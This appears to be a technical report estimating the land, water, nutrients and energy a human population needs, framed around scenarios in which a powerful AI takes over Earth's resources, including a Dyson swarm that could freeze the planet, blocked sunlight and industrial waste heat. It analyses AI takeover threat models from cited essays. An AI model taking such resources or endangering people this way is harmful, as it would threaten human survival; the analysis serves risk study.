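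If the LEDs turn 60% of their electricity into light, the lamps use 6.9 kilowatts per person. A solar farm on the 2,000 kilowatt-hour site would need about 700 m² to power them, and even perfect lamps would need about 420 m² (own calculations). Wheat in fields needs 550 m² at the yields Leger and colleagues use. Solar panels would therefore take up the land that stacking saves, even before counting power for cooling and ventilation. Indoor wheat needs far more panels than bacteria do because the electricity has to be turned back into light and then used in photosynthesis.

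Detailed comparisons of land use support the same conclusion. Kobayashi, Kotilainen and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical farming*, studied lettuce, tomatoes, potatoes and wheat in Spain and Sweden. With current technology, stacking saved enough land for the solar panels needed to grow lettuce, but not the other crops. With better lamps, farms and panels, it would save enough land for every crop except tomatoes in Sweden. The University of Oxford's *The hidden footprint of low carbon indoor farming* reports on a model of vegetable growing in nine regions. Vertical farms had the smallest total land footprint only in Reykjavik, where the outdoor season is short and renewable energy is plentiful.

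A reader commenting on Low-tech Magazine (2021) objected to this accounting because the electricity could come from wind, tides or nuclear power, and solar panels don't have to stand on good farmland. The objection is fair about land, since ten-layer wheat grown with nuclear power would need about 3.3 m² of ground per person plus the power station. But the wheat would use more than five times as much electricity as bacterial protein, which needs about 1.3 kilowatts per person (own calculations).

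### Food without living cells

Some foods need neither plants nor microbes. During the Second World War, Germany was short of fats and made margarine from coal derivatives. Chemists can also start from ethylene, or from a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and the carbon can come from the air. Godfray and colleagues think that factories could in principle make the building blocks of all the main nutrients this way.

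Fats are the most promising foods to make chemically because of the shape of their molecules. Many biological molecules, including sugars and most amino acids, exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things generally use only one. Chemical processes usually produce both, and separating them is hard. Fats mostly don't have this problem, and they would also supply the fat that a diet of purified protein lacks.

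Producing a person's calories from solar electricity might take about 55 m² of solar farm, or 0.3% of Earth's land for 8.3 billion people (own rough calculations). Of this, 20 m² would supply 80 grams of protein a day. The other 35 m² would supply the remaining 1,780 kilocalories as fat, if a factory could turn a quarter of its electricity into the energy of edible fat. That efficiency is a guess, about half of what Leger and colleagues give for methanol. A diet this high in fat would still need vitamins and minerals.

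### The limit for microbial protein

Better microbes and better panels could reduce the area further. Wise, Marecos and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production*, calculated the most protein that any microbe could make from electricity, carbon dioxide and nitrogen using known biochemical reactions. When the whole process takes place inside the microbe, the fraction of electrical energy stored in the protein is at most:

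$$\eta \le \frac{E}{e\,\nu\,\Delta U}$$

*E* is the energy in one molecule of an amino acid, the building block of protein, and *ν* is the number of electrons needed to make it. *e* is the charge of an electron, and Δ*U* is the voltage that drives the process. Bacteria that live on hydrogen and fix carbon the way plants do need 21.5 electrons to make one molecule of glycine, the simplest amino acid. At 2 volts, this is about 55 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of glycine (own calculation).

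Averaged over 19 amino acids, the best combination of reactions would use about 64 megajoules per kilogram and store 27% of the electrical energy. Leger and colleagues' process uses about 206 megajoules per kilogram of purified protein (own calculation), so microbes that achieved this ideal would need roughly a third as much electricity. Wise and colleagues calculate an efficiency of 8.9% from sunlight by also assuming ideal silicon panels that convert about 33% of the light and have no gaps between them. Most of the difference between 0.4% and 8.9% therefore comes from the panels (own calculation).

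| Food and power supply | Area per person | 8.3 billion people | 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor wheat, LEDs, today's solar farms | 700 m² | 5.8 million km² (3.9% of land) | 7,000 km² (0.005%) |
| Microbial protein, Leger and colleagues | 130 m² | 1.1 million km² (0.7%) | 1,300 km² (0.0009%) |
| Perfect microbes, today's solar farms | 38 m² | 320,000 km² (0.2%) | 380 km² (0.0003%) |
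| Perfect microbes, ideal panels | 5 m² | 42,000 km² (0.03%) | 50 km² (0.00003%) |

The areas are this report's own calculations for the 2,000 kilowatt-hour site, and they count only food energy. The last two rows leave out the power for stirring, heating and moving gases, so a real factory would need more area than they show. The microbes need oxygen to get energy from hydrogen, but oxygen stops the enzymes that capture nitrogen from working. A designer would have to shield the enzymes inside the cell, as some bacteria do, or supply ammonia from outside.

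### Which steps work at industrial scale

The figures for solar farms come from hundreds of working sites, and Leger and colleagues consider splitting water a relatively mature technology. Companies also grow microbes for food and feed on a commercial scale, but the established ones use other sources of energy. According to Muazzam, Samad and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial Proteins*, Quorn grows its fungus on glucose from starch, and Calysta grows bacteria for animal feed on methane. These businesses show that large tanks can produce edible protein, but they don't test the steps that would let sunlight and air replace crops and natural gas.

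Hydrogen dissolves poorly in water, so the tanks need vigorous stirring, and it can explode when mixed with oxygen. Methanol mixes easily with water and is simple to store for use at night, but too much of it slows the bacteria's growth, and making it from electricity is still at an early stage. Muazzam and colleagues add that tanks that run continuously are the most productive but hard to keep sterile for long.

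Growing the microbes on sugar from beets would avoid the unproven steps. Leger and colleagues calculate that a hectare divided between beets and a few solar panels would yield 2.7 tonnes of protein a year, enough for 90 people and more than twice what soybeans provide. Supplying one person's calories this way, however, would take about 710 m² (own calculation), well over twice the area that maize needs. With mature technology alone, microbes can therefore reduce the land needed for protein, but crops remain the better source of most calories.

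## Water, nutrients, materials and household energy

Besides food, people need water, oxygen, minerals, shelter and some household energy. Most of these needs are tiny compared with what Earth holds. Air is the difficult case, because people share all of it with whatever else operates on the surface.

### Drinking and washing

*Domestic water quantity, service level and health*, a report for the World Health Organization (Howard, Bartram and colleagues, 2020), recommends a minimum of 5.3 litres of drinking water per person per day. This is enough for a breastfeeding woman doing moderate work in fairly hot weather, so many people could manage on less. About 20 litres covers drinking, cooking and washing hands, faces and food, though this figure comes from experience and expert opinion, not measurement. People with a tap at home use about 50 litres, which allows for bathing and laundry, and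 people with several taps use more than 100.

Washing is a survival need too. Howard and colleagues cite an estimate that poor water, sanitation and hygiene caused 829,000 deaths from diarrhoea in 2016.

Rivers carry roughly 40,000 km³ of water to the sea each year. The table compares household needs with that flow (own calculations):

| Daily use per person | 8.3 billion people | 10 million people |
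|---|---|---|
| 5.3 litres (drinking) | 16 km³ a year (0.04% of river flow) | 0.02 km³ (0.00005%) |
| 20 litres (plus cooking and basic washing) | 61 km³ (0.15%) | 0.07 km³ (0.0002%) |
| 50 litres (plus bathing and laundry) | 150 km³ (0.4%) | 0.18 km³ (0.0005%) |
| 100 litres (several taps) | 300 km³ (0.8%) | 0.37 km³ (0.0009%) |

Much of the world's river water runs off in floods or through thinly populated places such as the Amazon basin. Even if people could use only a third of the total, 50 litres a day for everyone would take just over 1% of that third. People could also desalinate seawater. The supplement to *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* gives an energy use of about 10 kilojoules per litre or more. At 10 kilojoules per litre, 50 litres a day would take about 6 watts per person (own calculations).

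### Water for growing food

Crops need far more water than households do. When a leaf opens its pores to take in carbon dioxide, water vapour escapes. Ciani, Lippolis and colleagues (2021), in *Microbes*, give a figure of about 15,000 litres of water per kilogram of wheat protein. Since 2,100 kilocalories of wheat contain about 77 grams of protein, a person living on wheat would need about 1,200 litres a day, or 24 times the 50 litres used at home. That is 3,600 km³ a year for 8.3 billion people and 4.3 km³ for 10 million (own calculations).

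The larger figure equals 9% of the world's river flow, but rivers would not have to supply all of it. Ciani and colleagues' figure includes rain that falls on the fields, irrigation, and the water needed to dilute polluted runoff. About 110,000 km³ of rain and snow falls on land each year, and growing wheat for everyone would use about 3% of that. The wheat fields would cover a similar share of land, 3.1%, as expected if they received average rainfall (own calculations).

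Microbial food could save most of this water. Ciani and colleagues list water use of 200 litres per kilogram of protein for bacteria grown on hydrogen, compared with 6,000 to 7,400 for soybeans and 112,000 for beef. At these rates, 80 grams of protein a day would take 16 litres from bacteria, about 500 to 600 from soybeans and 9,000 from beef. If a person could get all their energy from bacterial protein, they would need about 105 litres a day, less than a tenth of what wheat takes (own calculations).

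The 200 litres is for Solein, a product of the Finnish company Solar Foods, and appears to be the company's own number, but it is chemically plausible. Ciani and colleagues say that a kilogram of hydrogen yields 2.4 kilograms of dry bacteria, so making the hydrogen splits only about 4 litres of water per kilogram of bacteria (own calculation), and the bacteria turn most of the hydrogen back into water. A factory that reused its cooling and process water might therefore need much less than 200 litres. Microbes fed on crops save little water, however. Fungal protein grown on sugar from wheat takes about 6,000 litres per kilogram, nearly as much as soybean protein.

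### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a lake, and a flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the water a river brings into the lake each day. Sunlight is a flow, and people need a constant supply of energy because their bodies turn food into heat, which they can't eat again. Water can be reused, because drinking it doesn't destroy it. People release slightly more water than they take in, because burning food produces about a quarter of a litre a day.

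Someone who recycles a material therefore needs a stock that keeps circulating, plus a small flow to replace losses:

$$S = F \times T, \qquad L = (1 - r) \times F$$

*S* is the circulating stock, *F* is the amount used per day, *T* is the number of days each cycle takes, *r* is the fraction recovered and *L* is the daily loss. If a person uses 50 litres of water a day, cleaning takes two days and the system recovers 95% of the water, that person needs a stock of 100 litres and 2.5 litres of new water a day. For 8.3 billion people, the stock is 0.8 km³ and the yearly loss is 7.6 km³, about 0.02% of river flow. For 10 million, the stock would fill 400 Olympic swimming pools (own calculations).

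The 95% figure is only an illustration. On Earth, sunlight already recycles water by evaporating it from the sea, and it falls again as rain, so even lost water comes back. People who had to recycle their own water would need machinery and energy to do this.

### Oxygen, nitrogen and phosphorus

A body releases about 20 kilojoules for every litre of oxygen it uses to burn food. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, this comes to about 440 litres, or 0.62 kilograms. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so 80 grams of it contains about 13 grams of nitrogen. Adults also need about 0.7 grams of phosphorus a day, which the body uses in bones, DNA and the molecules that carry energy inside cells. The table shows how these needs compare with the stocks on Earth (own calculations):

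| Substance | Stock on Earth | Yearly use, 8.3 billion people | Yearly use, 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1.2×10¹⁵ tonnes in the air | 1.9 billion tonnes (1.6×10⁻⁶ of the stock) | 2.3 million tonnes (2×10⁻⁹) |
| Nitrogen | 3.9×10¹⁵ tonnes in the air | 39 million tonnes (1×10⁻⁸) | 47,000 tonnes (1×10⁻¹¹) |
| Phosphorus | About 9 billion tonnes in known reserves of phosphate rock | 2.1 million tonnes (2×10⁻⁴) | 2,600 tonnes (3×10⁻⁷) |

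The oxygen in the air would last humanity more than 600,000 years even if nothing replaced it, and making food does replace it. Plants release about as much oxygen when they grow a meal as a person uses to metabolize it, and splitting water to feed bacteria also releases oxygen.

Nitrogen is plentiful, but most plants and microbes can't use it as a gas. Fertiliser factories turn it into ammonia, using roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram of nitrogen. Supplying the nitrogen in one person's food this way takes about 6 watts (own calculation). Farms need more than this because crops take up only part of the nitrogen in fertiliser, and the rest pollutes water or escapes into the air. Ciani and colleagues say that almost all the nitrogen fed to microbes in tanks ends up in protein.

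Phosphorus has the smallest reserves compared with what people eat. Known reserves would still last more than 4,000 years if people mined only what they ate and recycled none of it. Farmers apply roughly ten times what people eat as fertiliser, and much of it stays in the soil or washes away. But phosphorus is an element, so eating it doesn't use it up. An adult excretes about as much as they eat, and treated sewage could go back to the fields. If people recovered 90% of the phosphorus they excrete, replacing the rest would take about 210,000 tonnes a year worldwide (own calculations). Unlike water, which returns as rain, lost phosphorus mostly ends up in seabed sediment, where it can stay for millions of years.

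### The mass of bodies, buildings and air

An AI that wanted Earth for its matter would gain almost nothing from human bodies. At an average of 50 kilograms each, including children, the world's 8.3 billion people weigh about 420 million tonnes, or roughly 10⁻¹³ of Earth's mass.

What people have built weighs much more. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated that all the buildings, roads, machines and other objects in use weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. That is about 130 tonnes per person, most of it concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. The table compares these masses with the atmosphere (own calculations):

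| Item | Mass | Share of Earth's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of 10 million people | 5×10⁸ kg | 8×10⁻¹⁷ |
| Bodies of 8.3 billion people | 4.2×10¹¹ kg | 7×10⁻¹⁴ |
| Everything people have built | 1.1×10¹⁵ kg | 2×10⁻¹⁰ |
| The atmosphere | 5.1×10¹⁸ kg | 9×10⁻⁷ |

People also need new materials to replace what wears out. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) uses a minimum of 4.6 tonnes per person per year, including crops and fuels as well as metals and minerals. Current use is 12 tonnes per person. The minimum comes to 38 billion tonnes a year for 8.3 billion people, or 46 million tonnes for 10 million people. Supplying 8.3 billion people for a million years without any recycling would take about six millionths of Earth's mass (own calculations).

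The atmosphere is by far the largest item in the table, weighing about 4,600 times as much as everything people have built. The oceans are heavier, at about 2×10⁻⁴ of Earth's mass, but people need very little of their water directly. Each person's share of the air is about 620,000 tonnes, from which they use only 230 kilograms of oxygen a year (own calculations).

Nobody can isolate that share, however, because winds mix the air around the whole planet. The air's composition also has to stay within narrow limits. Burning enough carbon to use up a fifth of the oxygen would raise carbon dioxide to about 4% of the air (own calculation) if none of it dissolved in the sea, and breathing that much is dangerous. People living outdoors depend on the condition of the whole atmosphere, so the tiny amount they breathe is a poor guide to what protecting it would involve.

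### Energy for shelter, cooking and health care

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy a decent life would take in 2050 with the most efficient technology available. It lists what a person needs, such as 15 m² of floor space, 50 litres of water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. It then multiplies each amount by the energy needed per unit and adds up the results. It counts final energy, which is energy as it reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or fuel in the tank.

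The average was 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or about 485 watts, with a range of 13 to 18.4 gigajoules across 119 countries. This leaves out the energy in the food itself. The right-hand column shows how much of each item bare survival might need:

| Item | Decent living (GJ per year) | Bare survival (GJ per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Producing and distributing food | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooking and cold storage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
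| Housing, heating, cooling and light | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Water supply and waste | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot water | 1.0 | 0 |
| Health care | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clothing, laundry, schools, phones and computers | 2 | 0.4 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 |
| Power supply, shops and freight | 3 | 1.7 |
| Total | 15.3 | 8.6 |

The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. The second is this report's own estimate. It includes new clothes but excludes schools and computers, and it scales down power supply, shops and freight in proportion to everything else. Health care is the hardest item to judge, because many people now alive would die without hospitals, even though the species survived without them for most of its history.

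Bare survival then takes about 270 watts per person. For 8.3 billion people, that is 2.3 terawatts, about 1.3×10⁻⁵ of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. On the 2,000 kilowatt-hour site used earlier for microbial food, each person would need about 27 m² of solar farm, ignoring storage losses. That is 0.15% of Earth's land for 8.3 billion people and 0.0002% for 10 million. Decent living would need about 49 m² each, or 0.27% and 0.0003% of Earth's land for the same two populations (own calculations). Both areas per person are far less than the 550 m² of wheat needed to feed one person. If people ate microbial food, most of the energy in the first line of the table would not be an additional need, because the 1.3 kilowatts that the food takes already includes it.

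Later estimates of decent living energy are higher. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag give a global average of 22 gigajoules with current technology. Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues (2025), in *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios*, estimate 22.3 gigajoules with the systems in place in 2020. Transport takes more than half of that, 11.8 gigajoules. In their scenarios for sustainable development, efficiency gains lower the range across countries from 17–35 gigajoules in 2020 to 9–23 by 2040.

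These revisions make little difference to bare survival, because people who only had to stay alive would need to travel little. Without transport, Kikstra and colleagues' total is 10.5 gigajoules, compared with about 12.3 in the 2020 estimate, though the two don't divide energy into quite the same categories (own calculations). Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 96 studies in *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* and likewise found that estimates vary most for transport.

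All these averages assume that everyone gets enough and nobody gets much more. Millward-Hopkins (2022), in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, calculated that even the level of inequality people consider fair would raise the total energy required by 40%. An AI handing out equal rations could avoid this increase, but people dividing a fixed supply among themselves might not.

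Foragers in the late Stone Age lived on less energy, about 5 gigajoules per person a year including food, according to an estimate cited by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, food accounts for 3.2 gigajoules, which leaves about 1.8 gigajoules, or 57 watts, of wood for cooking (own calculation). Foraging could support less than 1% of today's 8.3 billion people, but 10 million people are only 0.12% of that population.

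A highly efficient house needs little energy to stay at a comfortable temperature. In the supplement's calculations for new homes of this kind, heating and cooling take at most about 0.9 gigajoules per person per year, or 29 watts, in places such as rural Canada and Scandinavia, and less than 0.3 gigajoules in South Africa and Portugal. These amounts are small because the Sun already provides nearly all the heat outdoors.

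## Sunlight as warmth, and the limit on waste heat

Growing food takes only a small part of the sunlight that people depend on. Sunlight also warms the air, land and sea, and people who live outdoors need the whole planet to stay warm. An AI could not keep them alive by letting sunlight reach only their farms, because winds and ocean currents would carry the farms' heat to the dark parts of the globe.

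Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface and over day and night, or 1.2×10¹⁷ watts in total. This is about 70% of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and clouds, ice and bright ground reflect the rest. Earth intercepts only 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The absorbed light is about 140 times what would fall on enough maize fields to feed everyone alive (own calculations).

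Ten million people living outdoors would need all of this warmth, just as 8.3 billion do, so warming the whole planet is a very wasteful way to keep a small population warm.

### The radiation balance

Earth can lose heat to space only by radiating it as infrared light. It warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it takes in. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance for an average square metre of surface:

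$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A) + Q = \tau\sigma T^4$$

*S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre. It is divided by 4 because Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight. *A* is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. *Q* is the heat industry adds. On the right, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a physical constant (5.67×10⁻⁸) and *τ* accounts for the greenhouse effect, which sends part of the surface's infrared back down.

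At today's average of 288 K (15 °C), the surface radiates 390 watts per square metre, so *τ* has to be about 0.61 for the two sides to match. Without greenhouse gases, *τ* would be 1, and the same sunlight would keep Earth at only about −18 °C (own calculations).

Because the temperature appears to the fourth power, it varies as the fourth root of the absorbed energy. Absorbing 1% more energy raises *T* by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C, and absorbing 1% less lowers it by the same amount. As a check, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates that Earth radiates an extra 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, which again corresponds to a change of about 0.7 °C (own calculation).

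The real change would be larger, because warming causes further warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces, and clouds change too. Climate scientists usually measure the combined effect by estimating how much Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, which adds a little under 4 watts per square metre. Their best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If sunlight works in about the same way, a 1% change would shift the temperature by 1.8 °C after feedbacks, or somewhere between 1.5 and 2.4 °C (own calculations), which is more than Earth has warmed since the nineteenth century.

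### How much dimming freezes the planet

A large enough cut in sunlight would cover the oceans with ice all the way to the equator, a state scientists call snowball Earth. Ice reflects more light than open water, so as ice spreads, the planet absorbs less light, cools and grows more ice. Past a certain point, this continues until the oceans are completely covered. Geological evidence suggests that Earth froze over about 2.4 billion years ago and again between 720 and 635 million years ago.

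Obase, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, tested how easily the present planet could freeze over. They used a climate model with today's continents and pre-industrial greenhouse gas levels, suddenly reduced the sunlight, and ran the model for 1,000 to 3,000 simulated years. With 91% of present sunlight, the oceans froze over after about 430 years. With 94%, they froze over after about 1,330 years. With 96%, they had not frozen over after 2,000 years, but the sea ice was still slowly changing, so the threshold lies below 96% and could be a little above 94%.

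Earth freezes less easily in other models. Obase and colleagues cite earlier ones in which modern Earth froze only when sunlight fell to between 89.5% and 92% of its present level, and they suspect that theirs is more sensitive because its snow can reflect up to 85% of the light. In *Thermodynamic Analysis of Snowball Earth Hysteresis Experiment* (2009), Earth froze over at 1,263 watts per square metre, about 7.5% below the present value (own calculation). A lasting cut of between 5% and 10% would probably be enough to freeze Earth.

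The threshold also depends on carbon dioxide and on how much sunlight the land reflects. Carbon dioxide is now roughly 425 parts per million, compared with 285 in Obase and colleagues' model. The difference traps about 2 watts per square metre, which offsets almost 1% of dimming (own calculation). Bare rock reflects more light than forest. According to *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026), a planet with bare granite continents in their modern positions and 95% of today's sunlight freezes if carbon dioxide is below 400 parts per million, and plants on the land make freezing less likely. If an AI cleared the forests, less dimming would be needed to freeze the planet, unless it replaced them with something just as dark.

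If an AI blocked part of Earth's sunlight for a few centuries while it built something, Earth could freeze and stay frozen even after the AI removed the obstruction. The 2009 experiment found that present sunlight can sustain either a warm Earth or a frozen one, because a frozen Earth is white and reflects too much light to thaw. *The Snowball Earth transition in a climate model with drifting parameters* (2019) mentions greenhouse gases as one way to melt the ice.

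In Obase and colleagues' simulation of a frozen Earth, the air averages about −33 °C near the equator and −73 °C at the poles. Some northern land still rises above freezing in summer because very little snow falls far from the sea. They note that their model tends to make summers on land warm, so in other models this land may stay below freezing all year.

Dimming would harm people well before it froze the oceans. At 1.8 °C of cooling for each 1% cut in sunlight, a 4% cut would cool Earth by about 7 °C (own calculation), roughly the difference between the last ice age and the climate in which people developed farming. The centuries of delay come from heat stored in the oceans and apply only to modest dimming. If sunlight stopped and nothing replaced it, the air would at first cool by about 2 °C a day. Temperatures far from the sea could fall from 15 °C to freezing in about a week (own rough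 calculation, ignoring heat from the soil and the oceans).

### Would a Dyson swarm freeze Earth?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could kill people without touching their bodies, because the biosphere will freeze once the AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere. A swarm inside Earth's orbit would certainly block daylight, but whether it would freeze the planet is less clear, because the swarm must shed the energy it captures. Collectors that used sunlight to run computers would turn all of it into heat and get hotter until they radiated as much energy as they absorbed.

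This was how Freeman Dyson hoped to find such swarms. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he expected an enclosed star to look like a dark object that gives off as much energy as the star inside it, but as infrared with a wavelength of around 10 microns. According to Wright, Dyson later clarified that this doesn't depend on how or why anyone builds the swarm.

If the infrared spread out evenly, Earth would receive as many watts as it does now. It would absorb more of them, up to 340 watts per square metre, because clouds and snow, which reflect much of the sunlight, would absorb nearly all the infrared. But the greenhouse effect would mostly stop warming the surface. The gases that now let sunlight in and hold infrared back would absorb much of the incoming infrared high in the air, where its energy escapes to space more easily. The surface would average about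 5 °C, 10 °C colder than today (own calculation, treating the swarm's infrared like Earth's own). Runaway growth of ice would still be unlikely, because new ice would reflect little of the incoming energy.

Such a planet would be dark as well as cold. Leaves can't use infrared, so crops and nearly all wild plants would die. Yudkowsky seems to have had this in mind in the version of his essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, where he imagines asking the AI for a hole in the swarm so that Earth gets "some sunlight not transformed to infrared". Without the hole, people would have to grow crops under lamps or microbes in tanks, and they would need a source of electricity.

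The 5 °C estimate assumes that the swarm covers every direction, uses the energy where it collects it, and radiates the heat evenly. An indifferent AI would have no reason to meet any of these conditions for Earth's sake.

It might well send the energy elsewhere. Collectors at Mercury's distance that radiated all the Sun's heat outwards would run at about 360 °C (own calculation), too hot for ordinary electronics. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a swarm that orbits very close to its star and transmits the energy, for instance by laser, to factories elsewhere. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) raises the possibility that energy could leave the solar system as radio waves. Energy could also go into lasting work, such as taking planets apart. If a third of the captured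 energy never came back as heat near the Sun, Earth would average about −22 °C (own calculation).

An unfinished swarm could be worse for Earth than a finished one. Suppose an AI began with a belt of collectors at Mercury's distance, in the plane of Earth's orbit. A belt about 860,000 km from edge to edge would hide the whole Sun from Earth all year but capture less than 1% of the Sun's light. Its infrared would replace only about 1% of the sunlight Earth lost (own calculations). Earth would then freeze, as Soares says, even though the AI had built only a small part of its swarm. Collectors on tilted orbits would shade Earth much less, so the outcome depends on a choice of orbits that has nothing to do with people.

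A swarm outside Earth's orbit would overheat the planet instead. A shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, where Dyson put his, would send each square metre of Earth up to 340 watts of infrared on top of its sunlight (own calculation), more than it absorbs from the Sun today. Peters nevertheless concludes that only a sphere reaching beyond Earth's orbit could both stay cool enough for solar cells and let life on Earth continue, and even then the planet would need some way of controlling its temperature.

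### Heat from industry

Christiano worried more about industry's by-products than about a Dyson sphere. A powerful AI could limit carbon dioxide emissions by not burning fossil fuels, but it would still produce waste heat, because all the energy that machines use ends up as heat.

The waste heat from human energy use is currently tiny. Balbi and Lingam put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over Earth's surface, this is 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which averages 47 gigawatts, or 0.0001 watts per square metre (own calculation). Their use has grown quickly since then, but it would have to double more than fourteen times to add heat equal to 1% of the sunlight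 that Earth absorbs.

Six doublings of the energy used by all industry together would be enough to raise waste heat to about 2.6 watts per square metre, or 1.1% of absorbed sunlight, and warm the planet by about 0.8 °C before feedbacks and 2 °C after them (own calculations). Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era, and at that rate six doublings take 210 years. If AI-run factories could double their energy use every year, six doublings would take six years.

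Balbi and Lingam discuss three levels of warming at which a planet like Earth becomes much less habitable. The balance equation shows how much power it would take to reach each of them, without counting feedbacks (own calculations):

| Warming | Possible effect | Added heat (W/m²) | Total power use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of much of the world's biodiversity | 20 | 10,000 TW | 9 |
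| 12 °C | Large regions too hot for people and most other mammals | 42 | 22,000 TW | 10 |
| 42 °C | Loss of the oceans' water to space | 172 | 88,000 TW | 12 |

With feedbacks, the first level would come after seven or eight doublings. The equation is crude, since it treats the planet as a single point, but it agrees fairly well with detailed models for small amounts of heat. Balbi and Lingam applied it to a projection for the United States and western Europe in 2100, with waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, and calculated 0.36 °C of warming. Climate simulations of the same case gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

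Waste heat that causes the loss of many species would need to double three more times to cause the loss of the oceans. Exponential growth would cover that range quickly, so the exact position of each limit matters less than whether the growth stops.

### Why the source of the energy matters

Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels all release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in matter, so all of it adds heat to the planet. A nuclear plant today turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt that reaches a factory adds about three watts of heat. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive turbines would add about the same amount, so fusion would solve the problem of carbon dioxide but not that of waste heat.

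Power from solar panels in space also adds heat if the AI uses it on Earth, because the light would otherwise have missed the planet. Each watt of electricity adds one watt of heat, plus whatever the beam loses in the air and at the receiver.

Solar panels on the ground use light that was arriving anyway. The ground would have turned most of it into heat, and the machines that use the electricity do the same a little later in another place. Panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels, which turned all the light into useful power, would add at most 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. Real panels add more heat per watt because they fail to convert most of the light. A panel that reflects 10% of the sunlight and converts 20% of it, on pale ground that used to reflect 30%, adds about a watt of heat per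 watt of electricity. On the sea, which reflects about 10%, the same panel would add almost no heat (own calculations). Wind, tidal and hydroelectric power add no direct heat.

Ground solar could at most capture all 340 watts per square metre of sunlight, if perfect panels covered the whole planet, and this would warm Earth by about 27 °C before feedbacks (own calculation). To use more power than that, an AI would have to bring in energy from outside Earth or release it from matter, and all of that extra energy would be added to Earth as heat.

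### How many people the planet could cool

The heat limit has also been used to estimate a maximum population. In a 1964 article for *New Scientist*, the British physicist John Fremlin assumed that engineers could solve every problem of food and space, and concluded that heat would finally stop population growth at about 60 million billion people, or nearly 120 for every square metre of land and sea. Their bodies alone would give off some 12,000 watts per square metre, fifty times the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, and the outer roof over them would have to reach about 400 °C to radiate that heat away (own calculations).

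Marchetti (1978), in *On 10^12*, considered a less extreme population of a trillion, which he still called intentionally unrealistic. Two-thirds of them would live in floating cities. Their body heat would add only 0.2 watts per square metre (own calculation), so the warming would depend mainly on how much energy each person used. He allowed 10 kilowatts each, about four times the present world average, which would add 20 watts per square metre. This is the first level in the table, for which the balance equation gives about 6 °C of warming before feedbacks.

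Marchetti proposed to cancel the heat by making Earth's surface more reflective. Sunlight at the surface averages about 200 watts per square metre, so reflecting ten percentage points more of it would send 20 of those watts back towards space. He called this "a very easy operation" and thought a budget of up to 50 kilowatts per person might be possible. It looks harder than that because he also wanted to build on only a tenth of the globe and leave the rest wild. To raise the average by ten points, that tenth would have to go from reflecting nothing to reflecting everything. Clouds and air would also absorb some of the reflected light on its way out.

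His allowance for food was also optimistic. He budgeted half a kilowatt per person for microbes grown on hydrogen, but the process that Leger and colleagues analysed takes about 1.3 kilowatts of electricity. That would still fit easily within 10 kilowatts.

Neither ceiling constrains the present population. If all 8.3 billion people used 10 kilowatts each, they would add 0.16 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. If they each used the 270 watts that bare survival might take, they would add 0.004 (own calculations). Any dangerous amount of waste heat would have to come from machines used for something other than keeping people alive.

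### Heat does not stay inside a fence

If an AI took a tenth of Earth's land and left people the rest, its waste heat could still affect them. Fusion-powered factories and computers giving off 1,000 watts per square metre across that tenth, about as much as bright midday sunshine, would release 1.5×10¹⁶ watts. Winds and currents would spread much of this heat around the world. Averaged over the globe, it would be 29 watts per square metre, enough to warm Earth by about 8 °C before feedbacks and perhaps 20 °C after them (own calculations; the second figure applies the feedback estimate well beyond the range in which scientists have tested it). Much of the land left to people would be too hot to live on.

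The size of a reserve is therefore a poor guide to whether people in it would survive. They need the AI to limit its total heat output. To keep the added warming below 2 °C after feedbacks, industry could release at most about 1,300 terawatts of new heat over the whole planet, about 65 times the world's current energy use (own calculation). The limit would be the same whether industry occupied a tenth of the land or a thousandth. It would slow the AI's growth on Earth, though the AI could still expand in space.

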